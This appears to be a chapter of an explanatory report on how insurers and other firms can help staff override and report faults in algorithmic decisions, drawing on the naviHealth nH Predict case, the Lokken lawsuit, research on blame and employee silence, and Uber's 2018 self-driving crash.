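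The reviewer's reason for an override also helps the insurer judge it. A reason such as "Lives alone, cannot climb the stairs" gives a fact that the software lacks, and an analyst can find out whether overrides for that reason turn out well, whereas "Seems too short" gives the insurer nothing to check. The best results in these studies came where staff plausibly had facts that the software lacked, such as the family records in Allegheny County and the merchants' knowledge of new products.

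Some people are also better at this than others. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites a study in which a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. A rule based on the average judge's performance would stop the best judges from overriding it too. But it takes many cases to identify them. If a reviewer was right in 14 of her 20 overrides, her true success rate could be from about 50 to 90 per cent.

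If an insurer finds that a class of overrides has poor results, it can reasonably restrict them, for instance by requiring a second reviewer's agreement. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval, and staff still departed from the tool's label in about a third of cases. An insurer that restricts overrides should still consider what reviewers report. An override changes a patient's care at once, while a report only prompts someone to check, so a report needs much less evidence. Suppose one reviewer lengthens stays for patients who live alone and gets the number of days wrong half the time. The insurer may be right to stop her from setting those stays on her own, but she is still right that the software has no data on who lives alone.

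## Setting targets, workload and blame so that staff can disagree

A reviewer who notices a wrong output still has to decide whether correcting it is worth the trouble. Her employer influences that decision through the targets it sets, the time it allows and how it treats her when she turns out to be wrong. Reporters and lawyers have documented this unusually well at naviHealth, a company that manages patients' care after hospital stays for several American health insurers, including its owner, UnitedHealth Group.

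### Length-of-stay targets at naviHealth

Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT interviewed former employees and obtained internal documents for a 2023 series on Medicare Advantage. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page for their work has the text of the series. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. Insurers attract members partly with low premiums, and naviHealth won their business by offering to share the savings from managing patients' care.

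NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home. A case manager enters the diagnosis, other illnesses and answers to questions such as how much help the patient needs to reach the toilet. The software compares the patient with similar people among six million earlier cases, then gives the estimate and a discharge date. Past stays are an imperfect guide to need, because some patients left early when they could not pay. For Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder who lived alone, the estimate was 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still could not dress herself. More than a year later, a judge ruled that the insurer owed her for over three more weeks of treatment.

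UnitedHealth's Optum division bought naviHealth in May 2020. Several former employees told Ross and Herman that the software was useful, but that managers treated its estimate as a date to meet after the purchase. In 2021, staff in at least two states complained in internal messages that naviHealth was cutting off payment for patients they had marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed antibiotics through a drip, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor replied that the physician who kept overruling them "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing", and told them to keep documenting their cases. A senior manager later told the reporters that the company had not been aware of the complaints, which would mean they went no further than a supervisor.

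NaviHealth's documents also required case managers to ketheir patients' stays within 3 per cent of the software's estimates in 2022, and within 1 per cent in 2023. The company measured this in aggregate, so under the 1 per cent target, ten patients with a combined estimate of 100 days could stay 101 days in total. One case manager had 27 patients, including a man with an estimate of 17 days. If all 27 had the same estimate, the 3 per cent target would allow almost 14 extra days in total, enough for one patient to stay 30 days. The 1 per cent target would allow fewer than five. Beyond that, she could keep someone longer only if others left early. The 2023 target counted patients who quickly went back to hospital, so a patient whose condition got worse could have helped her meet it.

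Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing her performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late. She blamed the late documents on her caseload. One of her patients could not climb the stairs at his home when his discharge date came, and a manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down on his bottom. Her case shows that the target counted in at least one dismissal. It doesn't show whether she would have kept her job if she had filed everything on time, or how many other people naviHealth disciplined.

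### UnitedHealth's answer and the Lokken lawsuit

UnitedHealth told Ross and Herman that naviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor encouraged employees to do so. A spokesperson said that the 1 per cent figure used company-wide data and was one of several measures, and that nobody applied it to an individual patient.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a fuller account, describing nH Predict as a support tool that helps staff and families prepare for a patient's discharge. According to the filing, about 2,000 care coordinators, whom STAT calls case managers, are allowed to approve a longer stay but not to refuse one. If they are unsure, they refer the patient to one of about 122 medical directors, physicians who apply Medicare's criteria without relying on the software. Coordinators do use the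 software to help choose when to check whether a patient still qualifies.

On this account, a coordinator can override the estimate herself, but if she has a length-of-stay target, each extra day she approves counts against it. UnitedHealth could therefore be right about who refuses care even if the former employees are right about why coordinators were reluctant to extend it. Walter's records are harder to reconcile with the company's account, because a medical director cited the 16.6 days when arguing that she no longer qualified. But that was in 2019, for a different insurer, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth.

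The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle, sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 with the family of another patient who had died. More patients and families had joined the suit by April 2024. In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue, which depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

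The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its coordinators and medical directors from November 2017 onwards, and on how UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict. The magistrate judge refused to order the release of the source code or the disciplinary records of every naviHealth employee. She included records from before 2019 because a change in incentives after the software arrived could be evidence. She also cited a Senate report's finding that UnitedHealth's refusals of post-hospital care more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That finding alone does not show how much of the increase came from the software and how much from naviHealth's other practices.

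UnitedHealth had until 29 April to comply, according to Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, and the judge later granted a further brief extension. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent everyone affected, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027, though those dates may slip. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs seek compensation for overpaying for their insurance. On 1 September, the judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer and asked both sides to propose new deadlines, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026). UnitedHealth's new defence is that courts cannot second-guess prices filed with a regulator. No court has yet decided whether the software replaced clinicians' judgement.

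### Why 90 per cent is not an error rate

The lawsuit is best known for the figure in headlines such as Ars Technica's *UnitedHealth uses AI model with 90% error rate to deny care* (2023). The plaintiffs allege in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that more than 90 per cent of denials are reversed on appeal, and that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal.

Suppose an insurer refuses 100,000 claims, patients appeal 0.2 per cent of the refusals, and 90 per cent of the appeals succeed. Of the 200 refusals appealed, 180 were wrong and 20 were right. From these figures alone, the error rate for all refusals could be anywhere from 0.18 per cent, if the other 99,800 were all right, to 99.98 per cent, if they were all wrong. Patients with a strong case may be more likely to appeal, which would put the rate well below 90 per cent. But the sickest patients may be least able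 to appeal, so the insurer cannot assume that those who didn't appeal had no case.

Both figures are also weakly supported. The plaintiffs plead the 90 per cent "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but have not yet had to prove it. They took the 0.2 per cent from a study of Affordable Care Act plans, which mostly cover people too young for Medicare. In Medicare Advantage in 2023, patients appealed about 12 per cent of refusals to approve care in advance and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). If they won exactly 80 per cent, the error rate for all such refusals was between about 10 and 98 per cent, depending on how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong.

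Even a reliable error rate for refusals would not measure nH Predict's accuracy, because the software also makes estimates for patients who never receive a refusal. To learn how often its refusals are wrong, an insurer would also have to sample the ones that nobody appealed.

### A model of when to override

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how targets and blame affect a reviewer's decision. She thinks the software's output is wrong with probability *q*. If she follows a wrong output, she suffers a loss *F*, which might include a reprimand, a lower score or a bad conscience. If she overrides a correct output, she suffers a loss *O*. Any override also takes extra time, which adds a loss *k*.

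If she follows the output, her expected cost is *qF*. If she overrides it, her expected cost is (1 − *q*)*O* + *k*. Overriding is the cheaper choice when

*q* > (*O* + *k*) / (*O* + *F*).

| Situation | *O* | *F* | *k* | She overrides when *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes cost her the same | 10 | 10 | 1 | 55% |
| Following a wrong output rarely gets her into trouble | 10 | 2 | 1 | 92% |
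| A higher quota makes time more precious | 10 | 10 | 4 | 70% |
| A target counts every override against her | 10 | 10 | 6 | 80% |
| Her manager protects overrides that have a good reason | 2 | 10 | 1 | 25% |
| Her manager rarely checks either kind of decision | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | never |

The second row could apply even if the written rules set the same penalty for both mistakes. If her manager examines every override but only one in five of the outputs she accepts, a penalty of 10 for following a wrong output becomes an expected penalty of only 2. She then has to be 92 per cent sure that an output is wrong before she overrides it.

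An agreement target adds to *k* because it penalises correct overrides as much as mistaken ones. In the fourth row, it adds 5 to the 1 already counted for time. At naviHealth the penalty would have varied, since a coordinator with days to spare under her target could extend a stay with little penalty, while one already over the target could not. Two patients with identical needs might then get different decisions depending on the month.

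In the last row, overriding the software takes more effort than she could save by avoiding a mistake. Whenever *k* is greater than *F*, she follows the software even if she is certain it is wrong. Real reviewers are less calculating, and many will correct an obvious error even when it means more work for them. But even a conscientious reviewer has to choose which doubts to pursue, and she will tend to drop those that take the most effort.

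### Evidence on blame

The best evidence on *O* and *F* comes from experiments on how people blame doctors who use AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021) gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and the patient came to harm. The advice was either standard care or unusual care. Participants thought a decision more reasonable if it was standard care, and also if the AI had recommended it. They therefore judged a doctor's decision most reasonable when the doctor accepted standard advice. When the AI recommended unusual care, whether the doctor accepted or rejected it made no significant difference. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* repeats the experiment and reports the same pattern.

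German doctors in the second experiment were more lenient than the American public, but the AI's recommendation influenced them more. The results suggest that a reviewer takes the greatest risk when she departs from an output that looks normal. If an insurer follows fourteen-day estimates for long enough, fourteen days may become the normal stay, and a colleague will find her decision to approve thirty days harder to defend.

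Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 participants. Participants blamed a radiologist more for missing an abnormality if an AI system had found it. The effect was weaker when they knew how often the AI made mistakes, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. Without that information, people may assume that the AI is nearly always right and that anyone who disagreed with it was careless.

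Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a later experiment in which the same team found that the order of work mattered too. Nearly 75 per cent of mock jurors thought a radiologist had failed in her duty if she read the scan once, compared with 53 per cent if she read it twice, although she reached the same wrong conclusion in both cases. A second reading lowers *O* but raises *k*, so it will encourage disagreement only if the employer provides the time. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would also reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality.

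Mock jurors read a short story and face no consequences, and most insurance reviewers worry more about their manager than about a jury. But *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study of AI in psychiatry, found that some doctors were wary of the legal risk of departing from an AI recommendation. This wariness may fade with experience. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a study in Britain's National Health Service, some radiologists were at first wary of disagreeing with software that prioritises chest X-rays. They soon became comfortable overriding it, partly because they could see the patient's history and earlier images.

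*Augmentation or erosion?* relays a report that the body handling negligence claims for the NHS in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. A doctor could in principle be liable either for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one.

### Evidence on time and skill

Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, describes an extreme case of time pressure. Patients are suing the insurer over a system called PxDx. According to Potter's summary of their complaint, it let Cigna's doctors refuse claims in batches at about one a second. That figure is an allegation, and Cigna is contesting the case. At that rate a doctor would refuse 3,600 claims in an hour, while spending one minute on each would take 60 hours. No plausible reward for catching errors would make up for the extra time. A doctor working at that speed would also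 have no time to form a doubt, so *q* would remain at whatever she believed about the system in general.

Pressure at naviHealth was milder but still considerable. The case manager with 27 patients had 40 in one recent week. In a 40-hour week, that leaves one hour per patient, including phone calls, meetings and records. She told Ross and Herman it was impossible to do everything correctly. An extension meant gathering more evidence and perhaps arguing with a physician, which would have taken time from her other patients.

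A reviewer's skill also affects *q*. Suppose that 400 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and that a skilled reviewer doubts 60 per cent of the wrong ones and 1 per cent of the correct ones. She then has 240 justified doubts and 96 mistaken ones, so when she doubts an output, it is wrong 71 per cent of the time. Her threshold for overriding the software is 55 per cent, so she acts on her doubts. After years of accepting the software's answers, she might doubt only 40 per cent of the wrong outputs and 4 per cent of the correct ones. Her doubts would then be justified only 29 per cent of the time. Because that is below her threshold, she would be right to stop acting on them, and overrides would fall even if her employer had not changed any targets.

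There is more evidence that reviewers' skill matters than that they lose it this way. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. But the experiment compared different people at one time. To show that using AI causes the loss, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for years and test them without the software.

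### Changing what disagreement costs

An insurer can begin by no longer setting staff targets for agreeing with the software. It would lose some control over costs, and Ross and Herman report that nursing homes have long made money by keeping patients longer than necessary. If 10,000 patients stayed half a day longer on average, the insurer would pay for 5,000 more days. It can still hold a senior manager responsible for total spending without setting a spending limit for each reviewer.

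That manager will still be tempted to pass the pressure down. Former naviHealth employees said that managers questioned whether people who repeatedly departed from the algorithm needed retraining, which works like an unwritten target for agreement. Other measures can also become agreement targets. Lynch said that naviHealth tracked how many of her patients appealed. Tracking appeals could in principle raise *F*, since wrongly refused patients have the most reason to appeal. But she said her supervisor told her that the number was too high and asked whether she was finding out why patients appealed. NaviHealth says it asks this to resolve patients' problems. A reviewer judged on the number of appeals can lower it by approving more care or by talking patients out of appealing, so the insurer should look at why appeals succeeded.

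A company can restore discretion quickly, as NaviHealth did. It used to require nurses and therapists to send certain requests straight to a physician, including most requests for rehabilitation from people who lived permanently in nursing homes. In November 2023 managers told them to use more of their own judgement. The company said the change followed an internal review and had nothing to do with growing federal scrutiny. One employee was astonished to be given "freedom to approve stuff" after such tight control. Staff who have been overruled for years may need more than an announcement before they use their new discretion.

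Quotas have to be lowered to leave time for overrides. Suppose accepting an output takes six minutes and overriding one takes thirty. If reviewers override 200 outputs a month, the extra work comes to 80 hours, or half of one person's job. Reading the files properly takes far more time. Five more minutes for each of 10,000 files is 833 hours, or the work of about five full-time reviewers. An insurer that allows time for the paperwork of overriding but not for the reading will get few additional overrides.

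If an override earns extra time, a reviewer who is behind can override a few easy files to catch up. The insurer can avoid this by giving the extra time whenever she opens a full file because of a doubt, whether or not she then overrides the output. She could still open files she has no doubts about, so someone should occasionally ask what she was looking for. Managers can also game this by granting the time on paper and raising the quota for everything else. Whoever checks for this should compare the hours reviewers actually worked with the number of files they closed.

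Equal review means examining accepted outputs at the same rate as overrides, with the same consequences for mistakes in either. At naviHealth, supervisors wanted to know why patients had stayed past the predicted date, while staff said they did not always learn what happened to patients who left. A reviewer in that position is questioned about the extra days she allowed but seldom learns when accepting a prediction led to harm.

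Checking both at a low rate is not enough, as the last row of the table shows. If the insurer checks one in five of each, with a penalty of 10, the reviewer needs to be 75 per cent sure before she overrides. The auditors would have to read 2,000 files a month, enough to keep two people busy at ten minutes a file. Seeded error tests can reduce this work. The head of claims should not choose the files, because he could pick accepted outputs that he knows are sound. Harsher penalties would be cheaper than more checking, but they would also encourage reviewers to hide their mistakes.

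Finally, an insurer can promise not to penalise a mistaken override if the reviewer recorded a relevant fact and a reason before anyone knew the outcome. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that clinicians record their reasons for accepting an AI recommendation as well as for rejecting one. If only overrides require an explanation, the requirement adds to *k* and makes agreement even easier. For a reviewer who handles hundreds of files a week, the insurer could ask for a reason on every override and on a random sample of accepted outputs. Whoever judges the reviewer's decision should also see the software's error rate for similar patients, since that information reduced the blame in Bernstein's experiment.

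Protecting reviewers makes mistaken overrides more common. In the model, it lowers the reviewer's threshold for overriding to 25 per cent, at which point three out of four of her least certain overrides would be wrong. This may be acceptable if a mistaken override means the insurer pays for a few unneeded days of care, while a missed error sends a patient home unable to climb her stairs. It is less acceptable if the two mistakes are equally serious. Reviewers may also paste the same reason into every file, which an auditor can catch by checking whether the stated fact is in the patient's notes.

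A manager who resents overrides can keep the promise and punish the reviewer for something else, such as late paperwork. As Lynch's case shows, a single case seldom settles the real reason. Over a year, the insurer can compare the ratings, pay and departures of reviewers who override often with those of colleagues who have similar caseloads and accuracy, but only if it keeps the records together. UnitedHealth Group told the court that naviHealth's personnel records were in at least three databases, that someone would have to open each file to find disciplinary action, and that the files might not include informal reprimands.

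## Getting doubts spoken and answered

Fair targets and enough time may lead a reviewer to correct the claim in front of her, but they do not get the software fixed. She also has to tell someone that the software keeps giving too few days to patients who live alone, and that person has to act on her report or explain why not. Firms lose doubts at both steps, because some reviewers do not report them and some reports get no response.

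### Why people keep quiet

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were studying part-time for a business degree. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to raise a concern they thought important with a boss. Twelve feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", eleven feared damaging relationships, ten thought speaking up would change nothing, and nine feared losing a job or a promotion. Most gave more than one reason, and the numbers are too small for their order to mean much. The participants had volunteered for a study of when people speak up, which may have attracted people with experiences to report.

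The fear of being labelled a troublemaker has a practical basis. Milliken and colleagues suggest, partly as speculation, that once coworkers see someone this way, they hear her questions as attacks and leave her out of discussions. She then gets less help, her work suffers, and the label seems to fit. An insurer that promises not to sack a reviewer for complaining still can't guarantee that the data team will answer her emails.

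Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 thought colleagues knew about the same problem and were also saying nothing. One man at an electronics firm said everyone he worked with was frustrated by a faulty system, but "nobody in Texas is responding". Several had seen someone else suffer for speaking up, though they never had themselves.

Silence doesn't always involve a threat. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used interviews and surveys to study beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted. They measured five:

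- a boss will take criticism of a procedure personally;
- nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution;
- going over the boss's head is disloyal;
- correcting the boss in front of others is wrong;
- speaking up harms a career.

The five beliefs helped predict silence even after the researchers accounted for other causes. Someone who holds them may not feel afraid, but speaking up can still seem "wrong or out of place" to her, a phrase that Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes from the paper.

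The belief that people need solid data before they speak up is particularly harmful with AI systems. The first reviewer to suspect a pattern has only a few files and a hunch, and if she waits until she can prove it, she will probably never raise it.

### Fear and futility need different remedies

Employees who speak up a lot may still be holding something back, though managers often assume they aren't. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing voice and silence at work*, combined earlier studies and found a correlation of only about −0.15 between how much employees speak up and how much they withhold. A manager can therefore infer almost nothing about what a reviewer withholds from how often she makes suggestions. For example, she may propose a better screen layout every month and never mention the hip patients.

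The same analysis found that psychological safety was more closely related to silence, while people's belief that they could have an impact was more closely related to voice. A six-month study that questioned people repeatedly found the same. *When is silence golden*, a meta-analysis covering 63,134 employees, also found that psychological safety mattered more for silence, and that autonomy mattered more for voice. Futility may be the more common problem, since *The Bridge*, a review from SIOP, a society of workplace psychologists, cites some evidence that apathy keeps more people quiet than fear does.

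If some reviewers keep quiet because they expect nobody to read their reports, a promise not to punish anyone solves only part of the problem. An anonymous reporting line offers a rough way to tell whether fear or futility keeps people silent, because it removes much of the fear but gives reviewers no more reason to think their reports will be read. If the line brings in many new doubts, people were probably afraid. If it stays empty while tests with planted errors show that reviewers can see the fault, they have probably given up.

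New channels can also fail to bring out doubts. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2022), a review of 158 papers, describes a study in which employees with more access to formal channels, such as suggestion boxes, used them for helpful ideas but became more selective about raising anything that might disturb harmony in the group. People also tend to feel anxious when they point out a problem and proud when they suggest an improvement. An insurer that wants to hear about faults should therefore ask for faults specifically, not just for "ideas".

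### How much psychological safety explains

The best-known evidence on openness comes from Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), which found more drug errors in hospital units whose staff rated their nurse manager and their teamwork more highly. Edmondson had expected units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer errors. Over six months, investigators looked for errors in eight units by reading patients' charts, visiting daily and collecting confidential reports. The rates they detected ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days and had a correlation of 0.74 with ratings of the nurse manager's coaching.

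Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report mistakes. A second researcher, who had not seen the error rates or the survey, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates except for one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* adds that managers in open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes, while managers in punitive units tended to wear business suits. Since units in the same hospital could differ this much, an insurer may not be able to tell from its average survey score that nobody in one claims team dares to speak.

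Splitting the errors by how they were found supports her interpretation better than the headline correlation does. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors that came to light only through voluntary reports, but 0.31 with errors that chart review also found, whose detection depended less on candour. With eight units, though, the true value of the second correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8, so the contrast is only suggestive. The study also couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected, so it doesn't show that the open units were safer.

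Later research has measured psychological safety directly. Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, pooled eight samples with 4,758 people and found a correlation of 0.31 between psychological safety and speaking up (95 per cent interval 0.26 to 0.35), after correcting for imprecise questionnaires. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 60 per cent of people who feel safer than average also speak up more than average, compared with 40 per cent of those who feel less safe, so many people who feel safe still say little.

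Even 0.31 may be too high, because only 13 per cent of the correlations in the wider research that Frazier and colleagues analysed used different sources for the two measures. In the rest, the same person typically described both the team and the behaviour, and a cheerful employee may rate both well. The link between safety and helpful behaviour at work, a category that includes voice, was also stronger in published studies (0.35) than in unpublished ones (0.26). The link between safety and task performance was 0.40 when someone judged the performance and 0.07 when it was measured objectively.

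These studies mostly count suggestions for improving how work is done. Morrison calls ethical voice the field's biggest blind spot, since the standard questionnaires don't ask whether people report fraud, harassment or other misconduct. Objecting to the deployment of a profitable AI system may be more like reporting misconduct than suggesting a change to workflow. Psychological safety can also help a team do wrong together, for example if a claims team openly agrees to approve files that nobody has opened. Frazier and colleagues cite an experiment in which psychologically safe teams were more likely to cheat if their members believed that good ends justified the means.

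### Training people to challenge

The best-designed study here tested a workshop, which is how many organisations respond to silence, and found that it did not work. *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015) describes practising anaesthesiologists who took a mandatory crisis-management course at a Boston simulation centre between 2008 and 2011. The researchers randomly chose who would attend a workshop on speaking up before entering a simulated operation in which a surgeon, a nurse or a fellow anaesthesiologist created a problem. Those who attended spoke up no more than those who did not. One trial can miss a modest effect, but the conditions favoured the workshop, because these doctors had just had the training and knew that no real patient was at risk.

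An earlier study at the same centre was more encouraging. In a 2009 paper, Pian-Smith and colleagues, including Raemer and Minehart, tested the two-challenge rule, borrowed from aviation, on 40 trainee anaesthetists. Under the rule, anyone who sees a danger raises it, raises it again if the answer is unsatisfactory, and then takes action or calls for help. The trainees worked through a simulated case, discussed the rule with an instructor and then did a second case, in which they challenged senior doctors more effectively. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice in the simulator. Trainees may also have had more to learn than the established doctors in the later trial.

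Observational studies are weak in a different way, because they can't easily separate the effect of speaking up from the effect of skill. ECRI's *Speak-Up Techniques Result in Improved Outcomes in Simulated Anesthesia Induction* (2012) describes 31 pairs of nurses and trainee doctors who dealt with unexpected events in a simulator. The pairs who questioned and corrected each other more also performed better technically, but this may be because skilled people notice more that is worth questioning.

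The most ambitious attempt is crew resource management, the training in communication and shared decisions that airlines introduced around 1980. It was partly a response to a 1978 accident in which a United Airlines captain circled near Portland, Oregon, with a landing gear problem until his aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. His crew had mentioned the fuel but had not insisted. In 2001 Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of this training. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and behaved better in simulators, but the reviewers could not establish from the studies that it prevented accidents, because crashes are too rare and airlines were improving their aircraft and procedures at the same time.

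Airlines taught junior staff to speak up, trained captains to invite and answer challenges, repeated the training, and observed crews in simulators. This combination may be why their approach looks more promising than a single workshop. An insurer that copies only the course for junior staff would not train the people who decide whether a challenge gets a reply.

An appointed devil's advocate doesn't need courage to object, because objecting is the job. Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, published in 2001, compared people who argued a minority view because they believed it with people who were assigned to argue it. Sincere dissenters led their groups to think more originally, while listeners who faced a role-player tended to think of more arguments for what they already believed. The experiments were short and measured people's thinking more than the quality of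 any business decision. A 1990 review by Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's unchallenged advice. An assigned critic therefore seems better than none, but if the insurer has a reviewer who doubts the software, it should hear from her before assigning a colleague to play the critic.

### When the output comes from software

In an operating theatre, the two-challenge rule works because someone is there to answer. A reviewer who thinks fourteen days is too few has nobody in the room to ask why the software produced that number. If the system can generate explanations, she may get a plausible reason that had little to do with how it arrived at fourteen. The people who could explain the number work elsewhere and may not know she has a question.

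Software is in one respect easier to contradict than a person, because a reviewer can't hurt or embarrass it. Eight of the 40 people Milliken and colleagues interviewed had kept quiet partly to avoid doing that to someone. But a reviewer who questions the whole system is criticising the manager who chose it, so all five unspoken rules apply again.

An overall accuracy figure also makes her objection look weaker. Suppose she raises it at a meeting and is told that the software is 97 per cent accurate. If only forty of 10,000 claims came from hip patients who live alone, getting all of them wrong would lower accuracy by just 0.4 percentage points compared with getting all of them right. The overall figure therefore doesn't answer her objection, though it seems to, and her only evidence is a few patients' notes.

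Employees may also keep doubts to themselves for fear of seeming opposed to AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that many already worry about being left behind if they do not use it. Where managers track who has adopted a tool, a reviewer who reports its faults may look like someone who hasn't learned to use it. She could protect herself by presenting herself as a keen user when she reports faults, but a colleague who thinks the insurer should not use the software at all doesn't have that option.

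Firms now hear that psychological safety will help them introduce AI, and *Safety First* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. The researchers surveyed 2,257 employees of one consulting firm, 56 per cent of whom used AI tools at work. Each extra point on a scale of psychological safety was associated with 30 per cent higher odds of using AI, equivalent to a rise from 56 per cent to about 62 per cent. Among employees who already used AI, safety did not predict how often they used it or how long they had been using it. Because the data come from a single survey, either safety or AI use could influence the other, or a third factor could explain the link.

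The study measured adoption and didn't require anyone to challenge an output. People may feel safe enough to try a tool in front of colleagues but not to say that the firm should withdraw it. A manager could cite the finding, run a programme on psychological safety and count the extra users as a success without learning whether anyone objects more readily.

Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports that 82 per cent of people who build AI surveyed by Movchan Agency had kept quiet in a meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 per cent mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40 per cent fear of losing shares in the company.

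The figure is weak evidence unless the agency shows how many people it asked and how it found them. The question also combined worries about catastrophe with doubts about an accuracy claim. Even at face value, 82 per cent is close to the 85 per cent of business students who said in 2003, long before these companies existed, that they had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern. Perhaps silence in AI firms is ordinary workplace silence, but the penalty for speaking up may be distinctive, because someone whose savings are in her employer's shares has an unusual amount to lose by delaying a product.

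### The warning at Uber

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit, e-mailed senior colleagues that its test cars were routinely having accidents. A car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, he wrote, and some of the people supervising the cars did not seem properly trained. He recommended running far fewer cars. Five days later one of the test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

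Uber was trying to catch up with its rival Waymo. The New York Times reported that its self-driving unit was under pressure to offer a driverless service by the end of the year, and that managers in Arizona wanted to give the chief executive a smooth ride when he visited in April. The previous autumn, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one. Some employees had told managers that a person alone would find it harder to stay alert.

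The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated the crash, found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The woman supervising the car was looking at her phone, which the NTSB gave as the probable cause. The agency also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks, its weak oversight of the people in the cars, and its failure to deal with the complacency that comes from watching automation. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The unit had no dedicated safety manager, and managers rarely watched the available recordings of the supervisors at work.

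Miller seems to have overcome most of what keeps people quiet. He put his concern in writing, supported it with figures, proposed a remedy and sent it to people who could act, but the cars were still on the road five days later. His e-mail has received much of its attention because of the crash, and similar warnings at other companies may have gone unnoticed because no crash followed. He did not predict this particular failure, and five days is not long for a large company to consider a drastic proposal. But the employees who worried about leaving only one person in the car had spoken up months earlier, and the NTSB later confirmed the problem they had raised.

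### Handling a doubt

A procedure can make someone responsible for answering doubts. The one below uses the insurer as its example and draws on the research above, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **She can report a doubt with one file and no solution.** The form asks what the software recommended, what she thinks is wrong and which patients might be affected. Finding the data is the investigator's job. This removes the unspoken rule that only people with proof may speak.
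2. **A named person receives it.** He should be able to read the claims data, and he should not have built the software or have a bonus that depends on it. He sends the doubt on to the manager who owns the system, because only she can decide whether to change it, but he stays responsible for getting an answer. Since managers tend to give high-status staff more credit for speaking up, he removes the reviewer's name and grade first.
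3. **The deadline depends on how many patients are waiting.** Suppose the software handles *n* such claims a day, a proportion *q* of them may be wrong, and the insurer can tolerate *L* more wrong decisions before it knows. The deadline in days is then *L* / (*nq*). With two claims a day, half of them possibly wrong, and a limit of five, the insurer has five days. Where one more error could kill someone, as at Uber, there may be no time to investigate first, and the firm needs a rule for stopping the system while it looks.
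4. **The reply gives a decision and the evidence for it.** The manager may have fixed the fault, or checked a stated number of files and found that the reviewer was mistaken. She may also have confirmed the fault and decided to carry on, in which case the reply includes her name, her reason and the date on which she will reconsider. If she needs longer, she may extend the deadline once. "We have noted your concern" does not count as a reply.
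5. **The reviewer reads the reply and can challenge it once.** She may know something that the investigator missed, such as the stairs. If she challenges it, or if the deadline passes, the doubt goes automatically to someone senior to the system's owner. She then doesn't have to go over her boss's head, because the procedure does it for her.
6. **Her colleagues see the outcome.** People learn whether to speak from what happens to others, so the insurer should circulate every doubt with its answer, including the ones that proved wrong. It should leave out names unless the reviewer wants the credit.

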